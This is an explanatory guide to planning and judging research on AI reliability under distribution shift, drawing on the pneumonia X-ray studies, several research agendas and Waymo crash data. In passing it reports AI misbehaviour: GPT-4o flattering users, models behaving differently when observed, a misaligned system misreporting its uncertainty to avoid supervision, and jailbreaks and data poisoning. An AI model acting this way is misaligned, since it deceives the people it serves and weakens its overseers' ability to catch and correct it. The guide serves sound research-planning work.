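# How to plan and judge research on AI reliability in unfamiliar situations

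## What counts as unfamiliar, and why average accuracy does not cover it

Most AI systems now in use learned their behaviour from examples. Engineers gather X-rays with their diagnoses, hours of driving, or a large part of the text on the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit the examples. The system is then used, often in a setting that supplied none of those examples, such as another hospital, a snow-covered road, or a company with its own unusual software. Research on reliability in unfamiliar situations studies how often systems fail in such settings, whether anyone could have predicted the failures, and whether any way of training or supervising the systems helps.

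Two presidential addresses to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) did much to shape the question as it is now posed. Eric Horvitz gave "Artificial Intelligence in the Open World" in 2008, and Tom Dietterich gave "Steps Toward Robust AI" in 2016. In *AI in Open Worlds* (2024), Dietterich described Horvitz's theme as the complexity of the world, which calls for sensing, learning and reasoning together. He described his own as the unknown, including failure modes that nobody has listed and categories and behaviours that the designers never saw. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published in 2016 by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, brought the question into AI safety by including robustness to distributional shift among five practical research problems.

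### What a test score measures

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example of the difficulty. The researchers used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. They trained image classifiers on the NIH images, the Mount Sinai images, or both, and kept the Indiana images as an outside check.

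At the two training hospitals, the researchers split the patients in the usual way: 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% held back until the final test. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its examples. But the test images, though new to the model, come from the same scanners, wards and radiologists as the training images.

In the standard statistical description, each case is drawn from a distribution P, which determines how often each input x appears and what its right answer y is likely to be. The error rate under P is the probability that the model's answer f(x) differs from y when (x, y) is drawn from P. The share of wrong answers on held-out cases from P estimates this rate well. If the true error rate is 1% and there are 10,000 independent test cases, the standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 10,000), or about 0.1 percentage points. Ten million more test cases from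 P would make this estimate more precise, but the error rate under a different distribution Q would still be unknown without an assumption about how P and Q are related.

Machine learning research usually assumes that the training data and the data a system meets in use come from the same fixed distribution. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies study of machine learning in places where failures can injure people, argues that this assumption has produced algorithms and theory that break down when the distribution changes, "as it inevitably does in real applications".

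Zech and colleagues scored their detectors by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen pneumonia image above a randomly chosen image without pneumonia. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The detector from NIH scored 0.750 on new NIH images and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. The detector from Mount Sinai scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.717 at NIH. Both also did a little worse in Indiana than at their own sites, scoring 0.725 and 0.756 respectively. But Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, so gaps of that size could be due to chance.

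The detector trained on both hospitals looked far better, scoring 0.931 on the pooled test images, but it scored 0.815 in Indiana. It was also hardly any better within either hospital, scoring 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Its higher pooled score came from comparing images across hospitals. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH, so Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia images in the pool and NIH supplied 80% of the rest. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without considering the lungs, would score 0.861. A separate classifier correctly identified the hospital from the image for more than 99.9% of the test images from these two hospitals, helped by features such as the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner to mark left and right.

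To check this explanation, the researchers drew cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both hospitals, the detector scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the pooled test and 0.641 in Indiana. The rise on the pooled test is well supported, but the fall in Indiana again rests on 39 cases. Of the three detectors trained on the natural data, the pooled one had the highest Indiana score, so pooling did no visible harm there. But a buyer in Indiana who relied on its pooled test score of 0.931 would have expected better performance than the detector delivered.

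### How one bad region sinks an average

An average also doesn't show where the errors are. Suppose a system is wrong in 1% of test cases, but always wrong in a kind of situation that the test didn't include. If one case in five is now of that kind, the error rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100% = 20.8%, and accuracy drops from 99% to 79.2% even though the model hasn't changed.

More generally, let p be the share of cases that come from the region, and let the error rate be a outside it and b inside it. The overall error rate is then (1 − p)a + pb. The test measured a but gives no information about b, and p depends on where people use the system. If a is 1% and b is 100%, a p of only 1% nearly doubles the overall error rate, to 1.99%.

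The same formula shows that moving a share p of the cases can raise the average error by at most p. A small shift can therefore raise the average error only slightly, but it can still break a worst-case guarantee. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026), a theoretical preprint, treats a benchmark score as a statement about one named distribution of tasks. It defines a "cliff set" as a group of tasks on which performance is below a required threshold and which arbitrarily small shifts in the distribution can reach. A guarantee of the form "never worse than this on any task it gets" fails at the first such task, regardless of the average.

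### The kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the situations a system encounters in use. The National Academies list three causes: training data that omits part of the intended range of use, training data from a simulator that differs from the real world, and a change in the mix of cases that makes rare ones common. When planning a test, it is more useful to ask exactly what has changed.

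Sometimes only the inputs change, and the right answer for any given input stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays fixed. For example, a hospital might buy new scanners that produce different-looking images of the same disease. The shift can also occur between departments of one hospital. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used portable scanners from different makers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted brightness, so that air appeared white. A classifier told the two departments apart on all 6,254 test images. Zech and colleagues found the reason only afterwards, when they looked through the images by hand.

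Base rates can change too. In label shift, P(y) moves while the sick and the healthy lungs each look as they did before. AUC within one hospital stays put in that case, because it compares one sick image with one healthy image however many there are of each. The meaning of an alarm, on the other hand, collapses. With its threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, the Mount Sinai detector correctly cleared 43.2% of the healthy images at its own hospital and raised a false alarm on the other 56.8%. If 34.2% of images show pneumonia, the share of alarms that are right is (0.95 × 0.342) / (0.95 × 0.342 + 0.568 × 0.658), about 47%. Put in NIH's rate of 1.2% and leave everything else alone, and the share is 2%. (The measured figure at NIH was 1.4%, because the detector had also become worse at telling the images apart.)

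A third possibility is concept shift, where the same image has a different right answer in the new place, so P(y|x) changes. The labelling software for Mount Sinai counted an image as positive when the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, while the labels at NIH and in Indiana were stricter. A doubtful patch on a lung could therefore count as pneumonia at Mount Sinai but not in Indiana. Better image processing cannot fix that, because the labels follow different definitions of a positive case.

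New categories are harder to handle, because the right answer is not among those the model can give. Zech and colleagues trained their models on nine diagnoses, which did not include COVID-19, Dietterich's example of novelty in chest X-rays. Dietterich had met the same problem years earlier, when his group trained a classifier on 54 kinds of freshwater invertebrates to judge the health of streams from the species living in them. The classifier was about 90% accurate, but the United States has some 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and a sample from a real stream also contains leaves and rubbish. The group estimated that separating unknown species from the 54 known ones would have a 20% error rate for both known and unknown species. Dietterich concluded that nobody could use the classifier until that problem was solved.

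All of this can happen without ill will, but an adversary picks inputs because the system fails on them. The National Academies show a photograph of a school bus with a faint pattern added. The altered picture looks identical to the original to a person, but AlexNet, the image classifier that made deep learning famous in 2012, labels it an ostrich. An attacker who altered X-rays could do the same to a pneumonia detector, although Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) considers such tampering less of a concern in medical imaging than in content moderation. The consequence for an average score is severe because the attacker sets p in the formula above and can set it to 1.

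When a model moves from one real place to another, these kinds of shift occur together. Every Indiana image came from an outpatient, while most Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which doctors order for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The images, the disease rate and the labelling rules all differed at once, so Zech and colleagues could not fully separate their effects. A shift can also raise the score. In *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO’s standardized methodology*, a detector of childhood pneumonia had AUCs 5–11% higher on outside images than on held-out images from its own source. The researchers traced this to the labels, because human readers had agreed with one another on more of the outside images. The outside test was easier, so a good result on it is weak evidence of robustness.

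### Systems that act

Each action a robot or software agent takes changes what it has to deal with next, whereas a classifier's answer doesn't affect which X-ray comes next, so more things can shift for robots and agents. The National Academies describe a drone-racing controller, trained by trial and error, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After someone changed the track slightly, human champions easily outflew it. The machine can change too. A car with a flat tyre, one of Dietterich's examples, responds differently to the same turn of the wheel.

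For agents, Majumdar includes the conditions in any claim about performance. The claim specifies a task, which consists of an environment, a rule for scoring success and, where it matters, a length. It also specifies a budget of computing, memory, time and tool calls. If any of these changes, the claim is a different one, and the old score applies only to the original.

An agent tested with a search engine and a text editor, and then given a company's payment system, can take actions that no test contained. Longer tasks bring two separate problems. First, the chance of failure grows with the number of steps, even when every step is familiar. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently, and any failure spoils the task, then a ten-step task succeeds 90% of the time and a hundred-step task 37%. Second, later steps are unfamiliar because they start from situations that short tests never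 produced. Step 80 starts from whatever the previous 79 steps left behind, including half-finished work and small mistakes.

The specification should also include how the agent is supervised. Suppose a person approved each command during testing, but the agent now runs alone overnight. Even if its inputs look the same as before, the test measured the success rate of the agent and the person together, and the mistakes the person used to stop now go through.

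### Rare situations and out-of-distribution ones

A situation is out-of-distribution (OOD) when, by a stated measure, it is absent from the training distribution or very rare in it. People also use the term loosely for anything unusual, which confuses how often a situation occurs when the system is in use with how well training covered it.

Hernias were rare in the NIH collection, with 227 among 112,120 images. A detector that missed every one of them would lose 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, which few people would notice. The National Academies warn that learning algorithms tend to improve accuracy on common cases by reducing it on rare ones. Still, the collection did include hernias, and engineers could collect more. It had no images of COVID-19 because the last ones date from 2015, yet the disease was common in hospitals in 2020. Conversely, an emergency that almost never happens on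 the road may be well covered in training if a car's software practises it thousands of times in a simulator.

The words "by a stated measure" matter because whether something counts as unfamiliar depends on the measure. CSET would call X-rays from another hospital's machine "near-distribution" and reserve "out-of-distribution" for something like an unseen type of tumour. That distinction makes sense if the measure is the list of diseases. If the measure is whether a classifier can tell where an image came from, the Indiana X-rays are far from the others, since Zech and colleagues' hospital classifier correctly identified 95.6% of them. Distance in raw pixels does not determine which images are unfamiliar because, as the National Academies point out, every image is far from every other in data with so many dimensions. The boundary is even harder to draw for models trained on internet-scale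 text.

A designer also cannot keep novelty out by specifying where the system may operate. A car approved only for dry motorways in daylight will eventually meet a type of vehicle that did not exist when its makers collected the data. The National Academies use the term "open worlds" for settings like this, where new things appear even within the approved conditions.

### Reliability, robustness and resilience

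The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which CSET quotes, defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Whether a system counts as reliable therefore depends on the conditions specified. The National Academies distinguish three terms by how far conditions depart from the expected. Reliability is good performance under controlled and expected conditions. Robustness is continued good performance when conditions differ somewhat from those expected, for instance after a slight shift away from the training data. Resilience is the ability to perform, or to recover, under conditions that nobody predicted.

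For the pneumonia detector, reliability concerns next month's patients at Mount Sinai and robustness concerns the patients in Indiana. Resilience concerns whether, in the first weeks of a new lung disease, anyone notices that the detector's answers no longer make sense, and whether radiologists can take over the reading while engineers gather new images. A test set of old X-rays cannot measure resilience, since much of it depends on the hospital's staff and procedures. Dietterich, who sat on the National Academies committee, describes a resilient system as "poised to adapt", a phrase he borrows from David Woods.

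Machine learning is still far from reliable enough for the most demanding uses, even in the narrow sense of reliability. In the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, committee chair George Pappas remarked that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97% accuracy, whereas builders of safety-critical systems would like one error in a billion. An error rate of 5% is fifty million times that rate, even before conditions change. The committee says that machine-learning researchers have worked mainly on the reliability of models in isolation and have begun to work more on robustness in recent years. It says they have done little work on resilience, and it lists ways of evaluating resilience as a research gap.

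## What existing research agendas ask for

The National Academies list ten research gaps for safety-critical machine learning, and the ninth includes the lack of methods for evaluating resilience. Other groups have published agendas that partly overlap with this list. Researchers can use these documents to see which questions others consider open, and some of the agendas lead to funding. They start from different failures, so they recommend different work.

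### Who wrote the agendas and who pays

The National Academies advise the US government, and the ten gaps they identify don't come with funding. The most direct route to a grant is through *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), an agenda from Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. Schmidt Sciences published it alongside a request for proposals, and the questions in it describe the kind of project the philanthropy will consider this year. The agenda doesn't include the amount of money available.

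In 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a government programme on making AI systems easier to understand, control and defend. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, responded with a programme called AI Forge. Its partners are the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute. DARPA's guide for applicants, *AI Forge* (June 2026), lists 15 research challenges. DARPA drew them partly from a workshop in January with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies.

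Universities will lead the AI Forge projects, with access to the companies' models and computing power. According to NSF, a forum of universities, companies and government bodies will fund and manage the work, and a nonprofit will run the forum. Neither the guide nor NSF's announcement gives the amount of funding. DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months, so anyone writing a proposal should check for a newer list.

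*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It drew on earlier lists from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI and from government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated the list in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They hope to influence how others spend research money but offer no grants themselves.

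The remaining agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, is by one researcher, Benjamin Plaut. It argues that many safety failures are failures under distribution shift, and that systems should learn to notice unfamiliar situations and act cautiously in them. Plaut works at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and the foundation Open Philanthropy has funded part of his research through a gift to the centre.

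### What each group thinks goes wrong

The National Academies committee concludes that safe use of machine learning in physical systems requires a new engineering discipline that merges machine learning with safety engineering. Machine-learning researchers usually assume that somebody has already collected the data, while safety engineers want to write requirements first, including requirements for the data. The training data serve as a learned component's specification, so engineers can't specify what the component must do without specifying what the data must contain.

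Schmidt Sciences is more concerned with what happens during training. It compares current AI development to alchemy because researchers add data and computing power and hope that good properties emerge. The objective they set is sometimes wrong, which is called misspecification. Training can also be underspecified, meaning that many different learned rules satisfy the objective equally well on the training data but act differently elsewhere. For example, the pneumonia detector trained on two hospitals could lower its training error either by reading the lungs or by recognising the hospital. Schmidt Sciences gives the example of a model that learns to seek users' approval when its developers wanted it to be helpful. It uses "goal" for whatever a system reliably steers toward across contexts, and leaves open whether the system has anything like a plan.

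Military users need AI systems that keep information at different classification levels separate, work with old equipment and act faster than people can check them. DARPA thinks these problems get too little research because solving them brings companies no immediate return. That is plausible for software that handles several levels of classified information, but much less so for reliability in general. Bengio and colleagues describe doubts about reliability and security as a leading obstacle to the adoption of AI agents, so companies that sell agents have a strong commercial reason to work on both.

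Bengio and colleagues also say that established methods, such as monitoring and deliberate attempts to make a system fail, could probably have prevented some recent incidents if organisations had applied them. They recommend research into why companies fail to do so.

### The questions they want answered

Some of the questions concern what a system should learn, and from what data. The National Academies committee wants tools for stating and meeting data requirements (gap 1), and public data sets that divide a task into scenarios and state how much harm a failure in each could do (gap 2). Suppose a scenario occurs with probability q, the component fails in it with probability e, and a failure does harm h. The risk is the sum of q × e × h over all scenarios. The committee wants this risk to stay below a tolerance across a range of assumptions about how often each scenario occurs.

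A car might fail in 1% of ordinary scenes, causing 1 unit of harm each time, and in 2% of foggy scenes with pedestrians, causing 100 units each time. If the foggy scenes make up 0.1% of its driving, the risk is about 0.012 units per scene. If they make up 5%, the risk is about 0.11, so the car meets a tolerance of 0.05 only in the less foggy climate. Gap 3 is the need for learning algorithms that work across such a range. The committee warns that a single model made safe for every mix of scenes may be so conservative that it performs badly, and suggests combining several models or switching between them.

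Gap 4 is to prevent or at least detect learning from correlations that have no causal basis, and gap 5 is to explain predictions with less manual work. Schmidt Sciences asks why training settles on one rule among the many that fit. It also asks what evidence would show that a training method had changed a model's goal rather than just improved its behaviour on familiar cases. DARPA asks for something close to this in its first challenge, which is to identify which internal mechanisms cause a decision and predict how those mechanisms will behave under stress.

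The agendas agree most on testing. The National Academies describe evaluation of the complete system where people use it (gap 9) as "largely a green field". They add in gap 10 that general performance scores aren't enough to judge safety, so each task needs its own measures. DARPA wants tests whose results credibly predict how an agent will perform on a real mission, and proposes disrupting the agent's surroundings mid-task to see what fails.

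Verification (gap 8) is more ambitious than testing because it tries to prove that a property holds for every input in some set. The committee reports that the leading methods work on small collections of small images and are orders of magnitude short of handling the networks in current perception systems. The usual set is every image within a small pixel change of a given image. This set is easy to define and helps against some attacks, but many purposes need other sets, such as "the same road in snow", which nobody can define so simply.

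Bengio and colleagues note that a system may be capable of worse behaviour than testers find. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to catch how strongly a version of GPT-4o flattered users, and the model affirmed some people's unhealthy behaviour. Bengio and colleagues also report a persistent gap between agents' benchmark results and the tasks they can reliably do, citing a 2026 Princeton study. They ask evaluators to record the system version, the task, the environment and the criteria for success, much as Majumdar does for claims about performance. Schmidt Sciences asks whether anyone can estimate the probability of failures so rare that they may never appear in a finite test. It also asks what would justify relying on a detector outside the settings where researchers tested it.

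The agendas pay less attention to recognising that a situation is unfamiliar. The National Academies ask for general ways to express uncertainty about complicated predictions (gap 6) and to calibrate it (gap 7). An image classifier can already give a set of labels that, under certain assumptions, is guaranteed to contain the right one 99% of the time. But a self-driving car has to predict the paths of all the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around it, and engineers have no standard way to express uncertainty about so many related quantities. The car finds out within seconds where everyone went, so it can correct its calibration as it drives, but in medicine the right answer may take much longer to arrive.

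None of the ten gap statements mentions novelty, although the committee discusses it in the surrounding text. The committee closes by asking, among other things, whether engineers can limit in advance how far conditions will shift, and whether they can estimate how many kinds of object are missing from the training data. Dietterich knew roughly how many species of freshwater insect his classifier had never seen, but a car maker has no comparable list of objects on the road. *Reliability & Trustworthiness*, a statement of open questions from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), addresses novelty more directly. It says lasting reliability depends on recognising distribution shift, detecting out-of-distribution queries and responding appropriately, and asks whether a system needs an understanding of the world to do this.

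The first of DARPA's five challenges on control is to build models that recognise the limits of their competence and stop to ask for guidance when the stakes are high. DARPA also asks for records of where each component of a system came from, secure enclosures for agents, ways to correct an agent while it is running, and the predictive tests described above. Its challenges on interpretability, which means making a system's behaviour understandable to people, extend the work on internal mechanisms to agents' plans and to failures that appear only after many steps. They also cover automated explanations and ways to judge scientific results that AI systems produce.

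The last five challenges concern attackers, who may poison training data, probe a system repeatedly or take over one agent in a group. One is to develop trustworthy measures of resistance to attack, and another concerns systems that keep learning after deployment. DARPA holds that the benefits of such learning outweigh its risks, but an attacker can feed the system false data, so it must distinguish an attack from a real change in conditions. The system has to accept some unusual data to adapt, but accepting all of it would let the attacker teach it.

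### Plaut's argument for caution

Plaut presumes that developers would probably not release a system that behaved badly in training, so if it behaves badly in use, the likely cause is a difference between the conditions of training and use. Plaut considers such distribution shift inevitable, because training cannot cover everything a system might meet in sufficiently general settings, and the world keeps changing after training ends.

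A second response is to accept the shift but train the system to generalize correctly every time. Plaut gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee on a counter holding only mugs and ingredients, and is then used on a counter that also has a vase. Breaking the vase could be good, neutral or bad. Three scoring rules could give +1, 0 and −1 for breaking a vase but agree on every scene without one. The training data fit all three equally well, so no amount of further training without vases can show which is right. The developers could add vases to the training data, but some other object would then raise the same problem.

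This premise is strongest for a robot that has learned only from making coffee. If the robot is controlled by a model trained on much of the internet, its training data included plenty of text about broken vases and people's reactions to them, so the example is hardly ambiguous. Plaut allows for this elsewhere in the agenda, noting that a situation absent from a language model's later training may still have been in its original training data. Broad training reduces the number of ambiguous cases but doesn't remove them, because the robot still can't learn from it whether this owner would rather lose the vase or wait for the coffee.

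The third response is constant supervision, in which a person checks each action before the system takes it. Plaut objects that there will be too many systems to supervise this way, and that people might be too slow even if each system had its own supervisor. A second AI system could do the checking, but it might misgeneralize too.

The remaining option is supervision at the system's own request. The system should detect that it is uncertain or in an unfamiliar situation, ask for help, and do something safe until the help arrives. This could greatly reduce the number of supervisors needed. If an agent makes 60 decisions an hour and a person needs a minute to check each one, constant supervision takes one person per agent. If the agent asks about only 1% of its decisions, one person can in principle supervise a hundred agents.

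But requests for help are unlikely to arrive evenly, because a shift often affects many systems on the same day. If the first snow of winter makes all hundred agents ask about 20% of their decisions, they need twenty people. Plaut concedes that asking for help may stop working when there are too many agents per supervisor. He would not deploy agents in high-stakes work without at least partial supervision. However, he expects commercial pressure to push companies to deploy them unsupervised, so he also studies systems that must be cautious without help. He and his coauthors have tested parts of the approach on game-playing agents and language models, and have proved theorems about simplified versions of it.

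Plaut says the argument doesn't cover every failure. Some faults already appeared in training, and the developers either missed them because they were rare or saw them and accepted them. Several agents can also cause harm together even if each behaves safely on its own. He regards privacy as largely a separate problem. He also doubts that caution can always reduce uncertainty. Sometimes the outcome depends on chance and someone has to take a risk, and he wants the supervisor to make that decision.

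A more serious objection is that a misaligned system, one pursuing something its developers didn't intend, would not ask for help. It could misreport its uncertainty and carry on. Plaut agrees that this is likely, but replies that asking for help is meant to be part of training, not a monitor to catch bad systems after release. Training this way should leave the system uncertain about its true objective, and so give it a reason to ask.

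This reply works only if the habit of asking carries over to situations unlike those in training. The argument began with this problem of whether learned behaviour carries over, and Plaut names the move from supervised to unsupervised operation as a critical kind of shift. His approach therefore suits systems that cooperate but make mistakes. DARPA's challenge on secure enclosures is a better starting point for systems that might not cooperate, because it assumes that the agent inside may be untrustworthy and limits what the agent can do whether or not it asks.

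### Four choices that divide the agendas

Researchers planning a project have to decide which kind of shift to study, how much of the surrounding system to include, whether to try to prevent failures or contain them, and how capable a system to assume. The agendas differ on all four, though mostly in emphasis.

| Agenda | Natural or adversarial shift | Model or whole system | Correct generalization or caution | Present or future systems |
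|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies | Mainly natural | Whole system, with its users and safeguards | Both | Mainly present physical systems |
| Schmidt Sciences | Both, including models that behave differently under observation | Mainly the model, with some work on oversight and groups of agents | Mainly generalization | Leading models now, superhuman ones later |
| Plaut | Mainly natural | An agent with a human helper or a safe fallback | Caution | Both |
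| DARPA | Both, with five challenges on attackers | Whole system | Both | Mainly present, with groundwork for later |
| Bengio and colleagues | Both, with much on misuse | System, company and society | Both, in layers | Both |

Success against accidental shifts is weak evidence of success against deliberate ones, and vice versa. A detector that flags odd-looking inputs may work well on snow and new scanners because neither is designed to evade it, but an attacker can keep adjusting an input until the detector stops flagging it. Plaut counts jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a language model ignore its safety training, as a form of distribution shift. Jailbreaks fit the definition, but evidence from accidental shifts cannot show that a system will resist them.

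Including the whole system changes what counts as success. A pneumonia detector that is often wrong on images from a new scanner might still be safe if it reliably passes those images to a radiologist who has time to read them. A study of the model alone would miss this. But a study of the whole system costs more, and its results depend on that hospital's staff, so they are harder to apply elsewhere.

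Caution requires a safe alternative to acting. A coffee robot can stand still, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway cannot safely stop. Better generalization is the only protection left when there is no safe fallback, while caution is the only protection when the training data does not determine the right answer. Most real systems will need some of each, and Plaut himself thinks broader training is probably beneficial.

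Researchers can test present systems against known right answers. Schmidt Sciences also wants work for the time when supervisors can no longer tell whether an answer is right, and asks which properties of a stronger system a weaker supervisor could still verify. Experiments on that question need stand-ins, such as a weak model supervising a stronger one, and it is uncertain how well the results carry over to superhuman systems.

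Some omissions are deliberate. Schmidt Sciences will not fund this year's applicants to build filters for a model's inputs and outputs, work on policy, or search for jailbreaks unless the search is linked to the basic science of robustness. It has a separate programme for projects solely on interpretability. Bengio and colleagues exclude policy research and narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The National Academies discuss language models only briefly, judging them not yet ready for safety-critical use, and none of their ten gaps deals with a model that behaves well only because it has recognised a test. DARPA's list has a separate group of challenges on attackers, while accidental novelty comes up mainly in the challenges on control. An earlier DARPA programme, SAIL-ON, was devoted to novelty.

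### How experts ranked the work

None of these agendas ranks its questions by how much good an extra grant would do. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, tried to produce such a ranking for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew. Fifty-three did so between December 2024 and March 2025.

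The experts rated their agreement with two claims about each area on a scale of 1 to 5. The first was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25.

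First place, with 21.25, went to predicting which new abilities appear as models grow. Next came tests of whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, tests for deception and related behaviour, monitoring of language-model agents, and tests of hacking ability. The areas closest to reliability in unfamiliar situations ranked lower:

| Research area | Rank among 76 scored areas | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
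|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of language-model agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Evaluation methods and metrics | 14 | 4.14 | 4.20 | 17.40 |
| Making evaluations more robust | 25 | 3.80 | 4.07 | 15.45 |
| Robustness to underspecification | 26 | 4.17 | 3.67 | 15.28 |
| Uncertainty quantification | 35 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 14.06 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 45 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 |
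| Robustness to adversarial perturbations | 65 | 3.25 | 3.00 | 9.75 |

Too few experts rated these areas for a funder to conclude that underspecification matters less than evaluation methods. Only six rated robustness to underspecification, and if one of them had given it one more point on both questions, it would have risen from 26th to a tie for 18th. Only three rated the importance of the top area, and all of them gave it a 5. If one had given it a 3, it would have dropped to sixth. The experts disagreed most about verifiable and robust architectures, and underspecification was also among the ten areas with the most disagreement.

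The result for evaluation methods is firmer, because at least 14 experts answered each question about them and their ratings were unusually close together. O'Brien and colleagues describe the ranking as directional. They couldn't check whether experts favoured their own fields, because the answers were anonymous. The definitions also put some kinds of research at a disadvantage. An area that needs five years or $50 million would score badly on tractability however important it was, and a threshold of 100 deaths favours work on weapons over work on errors that harm people one at a time.

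O'Brien and colleagues recommended that funders with less than $10 million to spend over two years support independent tests of dangerous abilities, tools for overseeing AI systems, and settings for testing groups of agents. IAPS also cited the survey in advice to the US government. IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI* proposes four goals for federal research, the first of which is to strengthen the security, reliability and assessment of AI models.

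The survey gives no guidance on image classifiers or robots. It focused on language models, and O'Brien and colleagues left out the 29 areas that too few experts had rated. These included robotics, safe trial-and-error learning outside language models, and the resistance of vision systems to attack.

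## Stating a reliability claim and working out how much testing it needs

The statement "this driverless taxi is reliable" is compatible with any number of crashes because it sets no limit on them. To make a claim that evidence can refute, a researcher has to specify the situations it covers, which events count as failures, how severe they are, the maximum rate allowed, and the confidence required. Simple arithmetic then gives the amount of testing needed. That amount is often more than is practical, so it helps to calculate it before the project starts.

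### The parts of a claim

Driving offers the best model for stating which situations a reliability claim covers. Engineers define a driving system's operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which they intend it to work, such as road types, places, weather and times of day. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, compares its crash rates with those of human drivers only on surface streets in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. It has driven too few freeway miles to compare, and none of these areas gets much snow. The results therefore don't show how its crash rates would compare on freeways or in snowy cities.

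A claim should also cover what the system does at the edge of its domain. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes an October 2025 crash near the Golden Gate Bridge. A routing error had sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101, where it stopped in the right-hand lane at a spot with no shoulder. Four vehicles got past it safely, but an SUV trying to go around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's published rules would exclude this crash from its comparison with human drivers, both because it happened on a freeway and because nothing touched the Waymo. The second rule is sensible, since police records of human crashes also omit untouched vehicles. But a city deciding whether to admit the cars would probably want to count the crash.

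The definition of failure can greatly change the failure rate. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Counting only crashes that were the Waymo's fault would remove most of these, but someone would have to judge fault each time. Those judgments can be difficult because a car that brakes unnecessarily can cause a rear-end crash. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, which makes its figures easier for outsiders to check.

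Each of Waymo's severity classes includes all worse outcomes, so "serious injury or worse" includes deaths. If the class excluded deaths, a system whose crashes always killed people would appear to cause no serious injuries.

A rate also needs to specify what is counted and what the count is divided by. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash per 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. In this example, comparing a company's rate of crashed vehicles with the public's rate of crashes would make the company look twice as bad as it is. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

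### From steps to whole tasks

An AI agent's failure rate could be measured per step or per task. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, and any failed step makes the whole task fail, a 1,000-step task succeeds with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. To raise that to 99%, each step can fail only about once in 100,000 attempts.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that steps fail independently. Suppose again that 99.9% of steps succeed, and that each task has 1,000 steps. If every task contains exactly one failed step, every task fails. But if all the failed steps are in one task in 1,000, which goes wrong at every step, 99.9% of tasks succeed.

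Testing whole tasks avoids this problem, because the steps within a task need not be independent, and it requires no more steps. Demonstrating a per-step failure rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 failure-free steps, as calculated below. Demonstrating a whole-task failure rate of 1% takes about 300 failure-free tasks, which is also about 300,000 steps at 1,000 steps per task.

### What a clean test proves

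Let p be the true failure rate. The probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a system gets through 3,000 trials without failing, its failure rate is at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

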